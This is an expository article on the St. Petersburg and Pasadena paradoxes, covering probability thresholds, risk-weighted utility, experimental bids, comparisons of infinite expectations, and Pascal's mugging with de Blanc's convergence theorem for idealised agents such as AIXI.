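The philosopher Nicholas Smith defended a weaker claim in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), where he used it to give the Pasadena game a definite value. He argued that for any lottery, there is some probability below which an agent need not consider the outcomes, and he called such probabilities rationally negligible. He reasoned that a practical norm cannot demand infinite precision. Under decision theory, people should already ignore outcomes with a probability of exactly zero, and a norm that includes an exact number should allow some tolerance around it. The threshold can differ between lotteries, so Smith's principle doesn't allow someone to ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million dangers.

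Permission to ignore small probabilities does not resolve the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a player who counts every prize and pays a fortune for the game does not violate Smith's principle. To rule out that choice, Smith would need to show that people must ignore small probabilities. This is harder to argue from a tolerance for imprecision, because anyone can calculate the probabilities in a coin game exactly.

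Monton defends a duty to ignore very small probabilities, which he calls "Nicolausian discounting", but he lets each person choose their own threshold. Someone could then choose the probability of 10,000 tails in a row as their threshold and pay close to $10,000 to play the St. Petersburg game. Kosonen adds that a personal threshold may be reasonable for a person's own preferences but is less so in ethics, where the question is which prospect is actually better. Monton admitted that he did not yet have a complete theory.

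### Repeated risks

Yoaav Isaacs, who co-wrote the argument about Lin, objected in 2016 that Smith's principle, together with a consistency principle Smith also accepts, sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. This can happen when a choice is repeated. Suppose a button pays one cent and has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing whoever presses it. Under Buffon's threshold, the danger counts as zero but the cent does not, so an agent who considers each press separately keeps pressing. Over 20,000 presses, the agent has about a 63% chance of dying and earns $200 if they survive.

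Smith and Monton both reply that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The risk from the whole series is far above the threshold, so the agent should refuse to start. This reply is sensible and matches how people think about habits such as smoking, but it needs an account of which choices belong together, and it doesn't help with a choice that someone faces only once. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, observes that an agent who excludes a possibility becomes indifferent between a small risk of it and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same risk. Breaking ties by ordinary expected value helps only if the options are otherwise equal, because the agent will still take the riskier option if it pays a cent more.

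### Paying to give up a way out

Kosonen's main objection is a money pump involving a single gamble, so evaluating choices together does not help. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump as a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays to end up with something that would have cost nothing to keep, despite foreseeing every choice along the way.

Suppose an agent uses tail discounting with a threshold of 1% and holds a gamble that pays $1 with a probability of 98%. In the other 2% of cases, a coin flip pays the agent $1 on heads and costs them $1 million on tails. The overall chance of the loss is 1%, so the agent ignores it and values the gamble at $1.

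Suppose a safeguard is added: if the gamble reaches the coin flip, someone will offer to cancel the flip for free. The agent knows they would accept, because by then the loss would have a probability of one half. With the safeguard, the gamble pays $1 in 98% of cases and nothing in the rest. After cutting 1% from each end, the agent values this at about 99 cents, a cent less than the gamble without the safeguard. The agent will therefore pay half a cent in advance to swap it for a version in which nobody offers to cancel the flip, even though declining both the swap and the cancellation would give them the same gamble for free.

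Half a cent is trivial, but the result would be the same if the possible loss were $1 billion. The agent violates independence, the axiom that someone who prefers one prospect to another should still prefer it when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. They would rather take nothing than the coin flip, but they reverse this preference when each option is offered with a 2% probability as part of a larger gamble.

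A defender can reply that the agent should plan at the outset to refuse the cancellation and then do so, which saves the half cent. Kosonen answers that this means turning down a free escape from an even chance of losing $1 million, and that no reasonable view recommends doing so. She also argues that a discounter would choose to lock in the refusal beforehand, even if nobody were trying to exploit them. She acknowledges that a committed discounter may say this begs the question by assuming that the original preference is irrational.

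The preference does seem wrong, whether or not anyone exploits it. But the objection does not support returning to unbounded expected utility, because Lin's preferences also led her to a guaranteed loss. Every rule for tiny chances of huge values has some drawback, and the choice between them depends on which drawback is easiest to accept.

### Buchak's risk weights

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a more gradual change in 2013. Her theory starts with the value of a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that describes the player's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak also discusses r(p) = p². Under that function, a 1/8 chance of winning $8, which has an expected value of $1, has a risk-weighted value of 8 × 1/64, or 12.5 cents, for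 a player who values every dollar equally.

In the St. Petersburg game, such a player is sure of at least $2. They have a 1/2 chance of getting at least $2 more, a 1/4 chance of getting at least another $4 on top of that, and so on. The value of the game is

2 + (1/4 × 2) + (1/16 × 4) + (1/64 × 8) + ... = 2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 3

So the player would pay at most $3, which is close to what many people say they would pay. Menger's method defeats this solution too. If the prizes are $4, $16, $64 and so on, the improvements are $12, $48, $192 and so on, and the value is 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + ..., which is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Buchak therefore also has to accept that some probabilities are small enough to make no difference. Her theory also violates independence, which exposes it to the same general kind of money pump.

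The two approaches treat losses very differently. A player with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing everything has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding the loss. Under r(p) = p², that chance gets a weight of about 0.9998, which leaves the loss a weight of about 0.0002, twice its probability. Someone using Buffon's threshold would ignore the loss. Buchak's theory can explain why a cautious person won't pay much for a remote chance of a fortune, but it gives that person no reason to ignore a remote chance of disaster.

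### What people bid

Buffon supported his analysis with what Neugebauer calls the first recorded experiment in statistics. A child played 2,048 games with prizes of 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the average payoff was 4.9 ducats. Buffon took five ducats as a fair price, but the figure depends heavily on luck and the number of games. David Tolman and James Foster simulated the whole experiment 1,000 times in 1981 and found an average payoff of 9.8 ducats and a median of 6.8.

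Chen and Wang thought few people would bid more than $20, and in experiments people bid much less than that. Neugebauer ran auctions among economics students in Hannover, who bid their own money. The highest bidder won the right to play but paid the second-highest bid, so nobody had a reason to bid less than they thought the game was worth. The prizes started at €1 and doubled. The median bid was €1.50 when the largest prize was €250, €2.01 when it was €1,000, €2.00 when it was €10,000 and €1.85 when there was no stated limit.

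To find the point at which larger prizes stop mattering, Neugebauer repeated the auction with about 230 students in Granada and set lower limits.

| Largest prize | Expected value | Median bid |
|---|---|---|
| €16 | €3.00 | €1.10 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €1.58 |
| €64 | €4.00 | €1.50 |
| €128 | €4.50 | €1.94 |
| €1,024 | €6.00 | €2.00 |

Bids were significantly higher with a €32 limit than with a €16 limit, but raising the limit above €32 made no significant difference. A survey of 361 people in a Hannover student restaurant found a similar pattern, with the median offer rising from €1 for a €10 limit to €2 for €16 and €3 for €32, then staying at €3 for every higher limit. Neugebauer concludes that people ignore probabilities below 1/32, much as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed.

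The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the flat bids suggest. In the first Hannover study, a single comparison had only about a 30% chance of detecting a small difference, although Neugebauer gets a much higher figure by combining all the studies. Diminishing returns could also produce almost the same pattern. A player with logarithmic utility who ignores their other money would pay €1.96 with a limit of €32 and €2.00 with no limit, a difference too small for any auction of this size to detect. Offers in the survey also rose with income, as Daniel Bernoulli's theory predicts.

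Other experiments suggest that small probabilities are not the whole explanation. In *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008) offered thirty people games of one to nine tosses, which they could play with their own money at 25 cents below the expected value. Most were unwilling to play, though no outcome was rarer than 1 in 512. In *The St. Petersburg paradox despite risk-seeking preferences*, Cox, Kroll and colleagues (2018) replaced the prizes with losses, and used waiting time as well as money. People made similar choices whether they stood to gain or lose, which does not fit the idea that they avoid the game because losses hurt more than gains please.

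The number of games also affects what people will pay. For *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, Benjamin Hayden and Michael Platt asked people 16 hypothetical questions about what they would pay for various gambles. Neugebauer reports that participants valued each game more highly when they could play it more times, and that their valuations seemed to approach the median result. This is reasonable because a prize that is very unlikely in one game becomes likely over thousands of games.

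These results don't show how much a rational person should pay. The participants may have bid low because they doubted that a lecturer would hand over a huge prize, because they disliked risk or because they made a mistake. Also, of the 99 people in the restaurant survey who said they would pay at least €5, only 19 bought the game when the researchers actually offered it at that price. And even if people do ignore chances below 1/32 when bidding a few euros on a game, almost nobody would ignore a 1 in 40 chance of dying. A theory of rational choice has to explain why a small probability should count in one case and not in the other, and people's bids don't provide that explanation.

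## Comparing gambles with infinite or undefined expected value

Someone who neither caps utility nor ignores probabilities below some threshold has to say that the St. Petersburg game has infinite expected value. Besides justifying an absurd price for the game, this makes it impossible to rank two such games by expected value, even when one is better. Even a tiny chance of playing such a game can also disrupt choices that have nothing to do with gambling. Philosophers have proposed several extensions of the expected value rule for these cases, but they work for some gambles and fail for others.

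### Better games with the same expectation

Much of the debate concerns a few variations on the original game. In this table, prizes are in units of utility, a negative number is a loss, and a "ticket" is the right to play a separate St. Petersburg game.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2^n |
| St. Petersburg | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2^n |
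| Petrograd | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 2^n + 1 |
| Leningrad | 2 | 4 | 8 + ticket | 16 | 2^n |
| Leningradskij | 2 | 4 + ticket | 8 | 16 | 2^n |
| Pasadena | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 2^n/n, lost if n is even |
| Altadena | 3 | −1 | 11/3 | −3 | 1 more than Pasadena |

In 2008, the philosopher Mark Colyvan introduced the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game whatever happens. It is clearly better, but both games have infinite expected value, so comparing expected values does not rank it higher. Toby Ord points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) that this comparison also fails when the difference is much larger. A St. Petersburg ticket has the same expected value as a coin flip that awards the ticket on heads and nothing on tails.

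A player could still choose Petrograd by dominance, the principle that an option is better if it turns out better in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant, the Petrogradskij game, that pays one unit less than the St. Petersburg game if the first heads comes on toss 100 and one unit more otherwise. Dominance doesn't rank this variant above the St. Petersburg game, yet almost everyone would prefer it.

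Colyvan's solution was to calculate the expected difference between two games instead of the difference between their expected values. For each possible number of tosses, one subtracts the St. Petersburg prize from the Petrograd prize, multiplies the result by its probability, and adds up the products. The relative expectation of Petrograd over St. Petersburg is

(1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 1) + (1/8 × 1) + ... = 1

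For the Petrogradskij game, the term for toss 100 changes from a gain of 1/2^100 to a loss of 1/2^100, so the total is 1 − 1/2^99, which is still positive. When both options have finite expected values, the relative expectation is the difference between those values, so it ranks the options the same way expected value does.

Martin Peterson found a pair of games that this method cannot rank. Leningradskij gives a 1/4 chance of winning a St. Petersburg ticket and Leningrad gives only a 1/8 chance, so Leningradskij should be better. But Leningradskij is infinitely better on toss 2, and Leningrad is infinitely better on toss 3. Multiplying these differences by their probabilities, 1/4 and 1/8, leaves both infinite, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

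Colyvan and Alan Hájek later suggested matching the outcomes by rank instead of by toss. This method compares the worst result of one game with the worst of the other, the median with the median, and so on. It does rank the Leningrad games, placing Leningradskij higher. Leningrad gives a better chance of winning at least 10 units (1/4 against 3/16), but it has an advantage only for amounts above 8 and up to 10. Leningradskij is at least as likely to reach every other amount, and its total advantage is infinite.

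Stochastic dominance is a simpler principle that also ignores which toss produced a prize. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Suppose the St. Petersburg game keeps its usual prizes but uses a coin that lands heads only 40% of the time. The chance of winning at least 8 units rises from 25% to 36%, and the chance of reaching every higher prize rises too, so the biased game is better. This is hard to dispute, but the principle settles few cases. It doesn't rank the Leningrad games, because Leningrad does better over a small range. It doesn't favour Petrogradskij either, because that game is only half as likely as the St. Petersburg game to pay at least 2^100 units.

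### The Pasadena game

The Pasadena game is harder to evaluate, because its total depends on the order of the terms. In the order of the tosses, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ... adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The order that halves this total puts two losses after each gain:

(1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + (1/5 − 1/10) − 1/12 + ...

Simplifying each pair in brackets gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + .... Each term is half the corresponding term in the first series, so the total is also half, about 0.35. The rearrangement neither adds nor drops a term, and it could not have changed the total if there were finitely many terms.

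The same gamble can be produced without tosses, which weakens the case for adding the payoffs in toss order. A single dart could be thrown at a line, with a hit on the first half winning 2 units, a hit on the next quarter losing 2, and so on. One throw has no first or second outcome, and the regions could be rearranged without changing any probability. Adding the payoffs in order of size is less arbitrary and also gives 0.69, and some later proposals use a similar idea. But the ordinary definition of expected value doesn't specify any order.

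Nover and Hájek introduced the Altadena game to show that the gap matters. It pays one unit more than Pasadena in every case, but neither game has an expected value, so comparing expected values cannot favour it. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that the usual axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg games, so a person could satisfy the axioms and still value Pasadena above Altadena.

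Colyvan first responded that the question of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed, and that people should use dominance as well as expected value. *Perplexing expectations* (2006) argues that the problem is well posed. That seems right, because the game's description specifies every payoff and probability, and someone offered the game has to accept or decline.

Relative expectation favours Altadena over Pasadena by exactly one unit, but it cannot compare Pasadena with not playing, because the difference in payoffs is then just Pasadena's payoffs, which have no expected value. Stochastic dominance gives no ranking either. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), which defends stochastic dominance as a general theory of choice, concludes that it is permissible to choose either Pasadena or a sure 100 units. The same would be true for any other sure amount, because the game can always turn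 out better or worse than it. So a player could permissibly pay a million units either to play the game or to avoid it.

### Long-run averages

In 2008, Kenny Easwaran argued that the fair price of the Pasadena game is about 0.69 per play. If a player commits in advance to a large enough number of plays, the average payoff will almost certainly be close to this figure, which Easwaran called the game's weak expectation. It is weak because the result holds only if the player fixes the number of plays beforehand. A player who can stop at any time can almost certainly make as much profit as they want, whatever the price per play.

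Weak expectations explain why 0.69 seems a better value for the Pasadena game than 0.35. But someone who plays only once will never see the long-run average. *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (Alexander, 2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth.

Some games have no weak expectation. Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, described the Arroyo game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/6, 4 with probability 1/12, −5 with probability 1/20, and so on. Multiplying payoffs by probabilities gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., the same series as in Pasadena. But the average payoff over repeated plays never settles, because extreme payoffs are more common than in Pasadena. In a million plays of Arroyo, there is about a 63% chance of at least one gain or loss of more than a million,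 which by itself would move the average by more than one unit. The chance of a gain or loss larger than the number of plays stays at about 63% as the number of plays grows. For Pasadena, the corresponding chance is about 6% for a million plays and falls toward zero as the number increases.

### Contagion

A person who never expects to play these games might decide to ignore them. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argued in 2012 that this is not possible for anyone who gives them a positive probability. Their example is a choice between pizza and Chinese food. Suppose that pizza would be worth 10 units and Chinese food 8, but that either evening has one chance in a trillion of ending in a Pasadena game. The expected value of choosing pizza is then

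(0.999999999999 × 10) + (0.000000000001 × an undefined value)

which is undefined. So is the expected value of choosing Chinese food, and the diner cannot use expected value to decide on dinner. If the possible game is St. Petersburg instead, both meals have infinite expected value and the rule treats them as equally good.

This is contagion, the spread of an infinite or undefined expectation to every option that has any chance of leading to it. It makes expected-value reasoning unstable. Ordinarily, a small error in a probability causes a small error in the expected value, so rough estimates are good enough. Here, raising the probability of the game from zero to even one in 10^100 turns a lead of two units into no ranking at all. Evidence against the game doesn't restore the ranking unless it reduces the probability to exactly zero.

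Relative expectation partly solves this problem. If both meals have the same chance of leading to the same game, that part of the comparison cancels and pizza is better by almost two units. But the method fails if the chances differ at all, which they probably would. The restaurants are on different streets, and a diner might be very slightly more likely to meet an eccentric gambler on one of them.

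The other obvious reply is that nobody will ever offer such a game, so its probability should be zero. Wilkinson takes this reply seriously in *The unexpected value of the future*, because people may know that the game will never happen, for instance because it would violate the laws of physics. Even someone who thinks it overconfident to rule out any particular amount of value could still rule out a process that produces amounts with exactly these probabilities.

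Wilkinson therefore gives a second argument, which doesn't need anyone to offer a bet. It applies to moral views that rank options by the expected total value of all lives, counting lives equally whenever they occur. Suppose that life spreads to many star systems or galaxies, and that the expansion of the universe eventually separates them so completely that no disaster can reach them all. Suppose also that each settlement has some chance of dying out and at least as high a chance of founding another. The total amount of life is then finite, but the probability of ever larger totals falls slowly. The average life might be good or bad, so the total value could be hugely positive or negative.

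Wilkinson represents this with the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is a/(b + |v|√|v|), where a and b are positive constants. For large totals, the chance of exceeding a given value halves only when the value quadruples, whereas in the St. Petersburg game it halves each time the value doubles. The gains and losses therefore both have infinite expectations, so the game's expected value is undefined. Under the expected value rule, even saving a child's life would not count as an improvement, because the future's expected value would be undefined whether or not the child survived.

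The model is very speculative, and growth without any physical limit may be impossible. Wilkinson answers that any positive probability of the model is enough, because of contagion. That inference is valid, but it has the strange consequence that a model almost everyone thinks is false would determine whether any action is better than any other. This seems a better reason to revise the expected value rule than to conclude that no action is better than another.

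### Infinite numbers as values

Another approach replaces the single symbol ∞ with a number system that contains many infinite numbers. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) use John Conway's surreal numbers, which include the ordinary numbers, infinite numbers such as ω, and infinitesimals such as 1/ω. These numbers obey the usual rules of arithmetic, so adding 1 to ω gives a larger number, and subtracting ω from itself gives 0.

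Suppose three gambles each offer salvation, worth ω, if a coin lands heads. On tails, the first brings a gain of 10,000, the second nothing and the third a loss of 10,000. If salvation is valued at ∞ instead, all three gambles have an expected value of ∞. Surreal numbers rank them correctly, with expected values of ω/2 + 5,000, ω/2 and ω/2 − 5,000. They also make a 0.9 chance of salvation worth more than a 0.1 chance, and they allow comparisons between gambles that mix infinite gains and losses. A 0.9 chance of gaining ω with a 0.1 chance of losing it is worth 0.8ω, while a 0.1 chance of gaining ω with a 0.9 chance of losing it is worth −0.8ω.

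This would also help compare options that each risk an infinite loss, as in some arguments about AI, but only if someone can say how large each infinity is. A 60% chance of losing ω is worse than a 40% chance of losing ω, but better than a 40% chance of losing 2ω. Describing an outcome as infinitely bad doesn't determine which number to use.

Chen and Rubio's theory covers gambles with finitely many outcomes, so it applies to Pascal's wager but not to the St. Petersburg game. Ord tries to cover both with the hyperreals, another system that contains infinite and infinitesimal numbers. A hyperreal number corresponds to an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls the corresponding hyperreal ω. The running totals of 2 + 2 + 2 + ... give 2ω.

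Adding the terms of the St. Petersburg game toss by toss gives an expected value of ω. A half chance of playing is then worth ω/2, and Petrograd is worth almost exactly ω + 1. But Ord adds the contributions in order of prize size, including sizes that no outcome pays. The prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on each contribute one unit, and all other sizes contribute nothing. The running totals are therefore 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, ..., and the value of the game is about log₂ ω. This is still infinite but far smaller than ω, so even a tiny chance of an outcome worth ω would be better. Ord acknowledges that the two ways of adding give incompatible answers.

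The second arrangement also fails to rank Petrograd consistently above the St. Petersburg game. If we count only prizes of up to 16 units, the St. Petersburg game has a total of 4, one from each of the prizes 2, 4, 8 and 16, while Petrograd has only 3.875, because its fourth prize is 17. If we count prizes of up to 17 units, Petrograd has the higher total, 4.9375 to 4. The same reversal happens at every power of two. Which game has the higher hyperreal value therefore depends on the ultrafilter, a technical choice in constructing the hyperreals that determines which positions in the sequences count. Ord calls a comparison indeterminate when it depends on this choice, so by his standard it is indeterminate whether adding one unit to every prize makes the game better.

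Ord's example of this problem is the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., which equals either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2 depending on the ultrafilter. He lists other limitations, including the lack of a principled reason to stop the sum at ω instead of, say, ω/2. He still thinks infinite numbers weaken the case for bounded utility, since people often adopt a bound only because they have no way to compare infinite expectations.

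Russell and Isaacs raise a more basic objection to any such number. Suppose some outcome were exactly as good as playing the St. Petersburg game. If it is no better than some finite prize, the game is better. If it is better than every finite prize, then having it for certain is better than playing, because the game always pays a finite prize. So no outcome could be exactly as good as the game, even if outcomes can have infinite value. A theory can assign log₂ ω to the game, but if an outcome also had that value, dominance would require preferring the outcome.

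Russell and Isaacs's objection leaves room for infinitely valuable outcomes. They imagine Maggie, who thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, compared with staying at home. She always prefers the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences are extreme, but they rank every gamble over the three outcomes and don't lead to the guaranteed loss that Lin suffered. Russell and Isaacs do rule out the endless sequence of options that the St. Petersburg game needs, in which each is at least twice as good as the last.

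### Symmetry and trimmed averages

Zachary Goodsell prefers to keep unbounded utility and as much of the standard theory as possible. In *Unbounded Utility* (2023), Goodsell starts from familiar principles and proves that the resulting theories are consistent, instead of proposing a formula and checking whether it gives plausible answers. Such theories have to give up Russell and Isaacs's principle for questions with infinitely many answers, because unbounded real-valued utility violates it. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) argues that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory.

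*Symmetries of Value* (Goodsell 2025) adds principles about changing every outcome in the same way. The ranking of two gambles should stay the same if every payoff rises by the same amount or is multiplied by the same positive number. It should reverse if every gain becomes an equal loss and every loss an equal gain. These principles can settle cases in which the expected value is undefined. Suppose a player tosses for a St. Petersburg prize, and a separate fair coin decides whether they win or lose that amount. Swapping the gains and losses produces the same gamble. If the original gamble were better than getting nothing, the swapped gamble would have to be worse than getting nothing, and vice versa, but the two are identical. So if the gamble is comparable with getting nothing, it must be equally good.

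Wilkinson's Invariant Value Theory reaches the same answer for symmetric gambles by a different method. It removes an equal amount of probability from the best and worst ends of a gamble, calculates the expected value of what remains, and takes the limit of that value as the removed amounts shrink to zero. The first step resembles tail discounting, but the method does not permanently ignore any outcome. It gives the Pasadena game a value of about 0.69, as Easwaran does, and the Aquila game a value of zero. An extended version compares two gambles by matching their outcomes by rank and trimming the differences. Unlike relative expectation, this version can rank options that change the probability of human survival.

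The equal trimming is essential, because removing twice as much probability from the top of the Aquila game as from the bottom would change its value from zero to minus infinity. Wilkinson defends equal trimming because no other choice values every symmetric gamble at its midpoint. Goodsell's swapping principle supports that valuation of symmetric gambles, but it doesn't show that the method is right for other gambles. The theory also violates independence, as tail discounting does. *Flummoxing expectations* (Wilkinson 2024) shows that proposed extensions of expected utility theory often fail to rank options even when the right ranking seems obvious.

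When the trimmed method gives an answer, it can be as extreme as the original paradox. Suppose the distant future resembles an Aquila game that is slightly more likely to turn out well than badly. The method then ranks any increase in the probability of reaching that future, however small, above any finite benefit to people alive today. It also ranks any chance of playing the St. Petersburg game above any such benefit.

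Wilkinson also considers a utility curve that flattens out for very large gains and losses, which can give the Aquila game a finite expected utility. But by Menger's argument, only a curve bounded above and below would guarantee a finite expected utility for every possible probability distribution over futures.

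## Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a stranger makes a vast promise or threat to get someone's money. The problem requires only a listener who multiplies values by probabilities. It does not require a coin-flipping game or a casino, and it does not depend on how one compares infinite expectations.

### Two versions of the offer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if he isn't paid, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Repeated carets are a notation for very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

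Yudkowsky grants that the threat is extremely improbable. For it to be real, our world would have to be a computer simulation, and someone with almost unlimited computing power would have to be standing in the street asking for five dollars. But even if the probability is a decimal point followed by as many zeros as there are letters in the Bible, and then a 1, multiplying 3^^^^3 by that probability barely changes the number.

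In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) retold the story as a dialogue with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to repay him 100 the next day. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would do so, so the mugger raises the offer to 20,000. Pascal replies that a repayment that large is much less likely than one of 100. The mugger then claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" who can grant any finite amount of happiness.

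Pascal values every extra happy day equally, without limit, and the 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^−16. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days in exchange for the wallet. The expected gain is 10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet, so Pascal hands the wallet over.

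The change from a threat to a promise rules out one reply to the mugger. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that a person can deal with the original version by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail. Muggers have less reason to threaten someone who they know will never give in. This policy gives no reason to refuse Bostrom's mugger, who offers a trade.

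Pascal's wager is easier to resist than either version of the mugging. One reply to the wager is to imagine a god who rewards only atheists, or any number of rival gods. If each god offers an infinite reward, the offers are equal in expected value whatever their probabilities. Finite offers generally are not. When Pascal admits he has doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite".

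### How stakes outgrow probabilities

Yudkowsky's version is aimed at Solomonoff induction, a way of assigning probabilities that formalizes Occam's razor. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that would produce the observed data. If the shortest program for a hypothesis is K bits long, the hypothesis starts with a probability of roughly 2^−K, so every extra bit halves it. A hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to describe is about a million times less probable.

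This penalty is large by everyday standards, but it depends only on the length of the description, and a short description can specify an enormous number. The table shows how complex a hypothesis would need to be for the penalty to cancel out the number of lives at stake.

| Lives at stake | Bits needed to cancel them out |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | about 60 |
| 10^100 (a googol) | about 332 |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | about 3.3 × 10^100 |
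| 3^^^3 | roughly a tower of threes one level shorter |

In a later post, *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepted that 332 bits might be a fair estimate for the first two rows. "Matrix Lord" is a short phrase, but a complete description of such a being and its universe would be long. This argument doesn't extend to a googolplex, because the description would need far more bits than the observable universe has atoms. By this standard, Bostrom's promise of 10^18 days is too small to cause trouble, because Yudkowsky would give it a probability below 1 in 10^18. Bostrom's Pascal loses his wallet because he names a fairly high probability, whereas Yudkowsky's mugger can win against anyone who penalizes only complexity.

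One could also penalize hypotheses that need a lot of computing time or memory. Yudkowsky thought this would solve the problem but would also require believing strange things about physics. Simulating small lights on a painted backdrop takes much less computation than simulating billions of galaxies, so someone who used this penalty would have to favour the hypothesis that the night sky is a backdrop.

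Most people would dismiss the mugger's claim and keep their money. Yudkowsky worried that an AI programmed to follow the calculation would have no separate sense that the answer was absurd. The problem could arise even without a mugger, because an agent that considers every hypothesis will consider some in which an ordinary action affects 3^^^3 people, and these could determine everything it does.

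### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, showed that the problem is more serious than one bad trade. For an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, a computable utility function has finite, well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. An environment here is a rule that determines what the agent perceives next, given everything it has done. The later theorem makes four assumptions:

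1. The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce.
2. A program can calculate, from the description of any such environment, a positive number that its probability is not below. A prior that gives the nth program a weight of 1/2^n meets this condition.
3. The agent's utility depends only on the sequence of its perceptions.
4. For any number, however large, some finite series of perceptions guarantees at least that much utility, and a program can verify this.

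Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same computable sense, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The proof uses a function B that grows so fast that no computable function can stay above it. If all computer programs are put in a numbered list, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs prints before stopping. If a computable function f stayed above B, somebody could write a program that finds its own position k in the list, calculates f(k), adds one and prints the result. B(k) would then be at least f(k) + 1, so f would not stay above B.

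For each n, one can build an environment around whichever of the first n programs prints B(n). The environment reproduces everything the agent has already observed. It then runs the program, searches for a series of perceptions worth at least B(n), and shows it to the agent. By the second assumption, the probability of this environment is at least 1/q(n), where q is a function a computer can calculate. Since B exceeds q infinitely often, there are infinitely many environments whose utility is at least 1 divided by their probability. Each one adds at least 1 to the expected utility, as each row of the St. Petersburg table adds a dollar, so the sum cannot be finite.

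These environments fit everything the agent has seen, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, never makes them less probable than they were at the start.

Colyvan's relative expectation, which compares policies directly, does not avoid this problem. It would cancel out the environments in this proof, because they provide their reward whatever the agent does. But the same construction also yields environments that give the reward only if the agent's next action is A, and others that give it only if the action is B. The difference in reward between doing A and doing B then contains infinitely many large positive and large negative terms, so its expectation is also undefined.

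De Blanc had in mind agents such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal AI with unlimited computing power, which chooses actions by comparing their expected utilities. If such an agent had an unbounded utility function that met de Blanc's conditions, those expected utilities would be undefined, so it could not compare them. No real system can consider every computable environment. A system that considered only a finite list of environments would get finite expected utilities, but these could change completely whenever the list became longer.

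De Blanc thought the third assumption was probably the most questionable. People care about their families themselves, not only about perceiving them. If utility depends on the world itself, the theorem doesn't apply, and whether the expectation is finite depends on the details. The agent could also exclude some computable environments or have a utility function that no program can calculate. De Blanc called a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest solution, since it guarantees a finite expectation.

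A finite expectation does not guarantee a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions and requires them to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories that match for long enough must have nearly the same utility. If the agent has finitely many actions and observations at each step, every continuous utility function is bounded. Without continuity, there may be no best time to act. For example, if taking an action at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never taking it is worth nothing, the agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

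### Doubting larger promises more

In Bostrom's version, Pascal makes an obvious negotiating mistake by stating a single probability that applies to any promise the mugger might make, and then letting the mugger choose the promise. The philosopher Peter Baumann's reply, *Counting on numbers* (2009), compares this to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher one wins, so neither should agree to go first.

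Pascal could insist on hearing the promise before estimating how likely the mugger is to keep it. To ensure that no promise could be big enough to persuade him, his probability would have to fall at least as fast as the promise grows. It is reasonable for it to fall somewhat, because a liar loses nothing by naming a bigger number. But someone who can break the laws of physics to provide a quadrillion happy days could probably provide two quadrillion, so it is hard to see why doubling the promise should always halve the probability.

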